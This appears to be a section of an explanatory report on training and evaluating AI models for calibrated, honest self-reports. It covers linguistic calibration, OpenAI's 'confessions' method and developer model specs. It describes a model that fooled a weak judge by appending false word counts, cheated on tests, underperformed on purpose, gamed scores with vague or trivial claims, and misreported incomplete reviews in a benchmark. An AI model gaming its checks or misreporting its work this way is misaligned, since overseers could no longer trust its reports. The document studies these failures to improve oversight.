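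"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes training Llama 2 7B in two steps. In the first, the researchers sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into one, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the samples gave one answer and 5% gave another, the merged paragraph would convey those odds. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly. In the second step, a language model standing in for a human reader read each new paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so deliberate errors that misled the reader would lower the reward.

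Readers of the trained model made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of a model trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. This held for both human and simulated readers. In tests with simulated readers, it also held for science questions and biographies, which weren't part of the training. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so a reviewer who knows the subject may respond differently to the same hedges.

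### Rewarding a separate, honest account

OpenAI has tried rewarding a model separately for doing good work and for describing that work honestly, a method explained in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After answering, the model is asked to write a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether its answer achieved it, and mentions any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

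Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is then the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating is more likely to earn the reward for the task. The judge of the confession may also be easy to fool half the time, but a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating is more likely to earn the confession reward than denying it.

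In one experiment that supports this, the model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting graded both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100% accuracy.

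In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made the model more likely to name the instruction it had broken, where before it had said it was unsure. Results appeared to decline in one test, on deliberate underperformance. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted that its answers were wrong but not why it had given them.

Confessions work worse when a model is honestly mistaken than when it has knowingly cut corners, and for a reviewer this is their most important limit. An assistant that knows it skipped 50 comparisons can report them, but one that misread a 4 as a 9 doesn't know there is an error to report. Confessions therefore help more directly with overclaims and omissions than with calibration. They also come after the work, and a model may answer every question on the form honestly without mentioning a problem that the form doesn't ask about.

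### Gaming a trained signal

A model rewarded by a scoring rule might learn to raise its score instead of reporting its uncertainty. For example, it could give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, though the bounded Brier term removes the incentive to do so. Vagueness is harder to rule out. Band and colleagues were surprised that the first step of their training alone produced more accurate biographies than training for factual accuracy did. They attribute this to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. "He worked in motor racing" is more likely to be correct than a claim that names his team and the year, but it is less useful.

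A model can also improve its score by adding easy claims. If the assistant in the worked example added 150 statements such as "the report has a contents page", gave them all 100% confidence and got them all right, its calibration error would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, but its 95% claims would be as unreliable as before. Setting the list of claims in advance prevents this.

Confessions have a similar weakness. A judge can easily verify an admission that comes with evidence. But if a model reports that everything went well, or confesses to something trivial, the judge can't rule out something worse without checking the whole answer. The argument that honesty is easiest may therefore fail as models get better at predicting what a judge will miss. Barak and colleagues claim only that honesty is currently easier than a convincing lie, not that their judge is impossible to fool. The word-count experiment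 supports their claim for faults that are simple to demonstrate.

These replies justify using trained signals, but only with checks. The best check is an audit based on outcomes that played no part in training. Once a team uses audit results to train or select a model, it needs new claims for the next audit.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2026 version, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. The commentator Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the model should also seek clarification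 where needed.

In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and honest about what it did and didn't do. Comparing the two documents in general terms, Mowshowitz says the Model Spec consists mainly of principles and rules for action, while the constitution emphasises character. Their guidance on uncertainty is much the same, and neither document commits its developer to a particular level of calibration error.

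The measured behaviour falls well short of both. In OverclaimBench, every model from both companies gave misleading reports in most of its incomplete reviews. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in that test before the October update, so their results reflect earlier guidance and training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new version.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The tests cover the whole document, including style, safety and conflicts between instructions, so a model could score well overall and still be poorly calibrated. A team choosing a model should ask for results on uncertainty alone, preferably on work like the team's own, and treat the written norms as a statement of the developer's aims.
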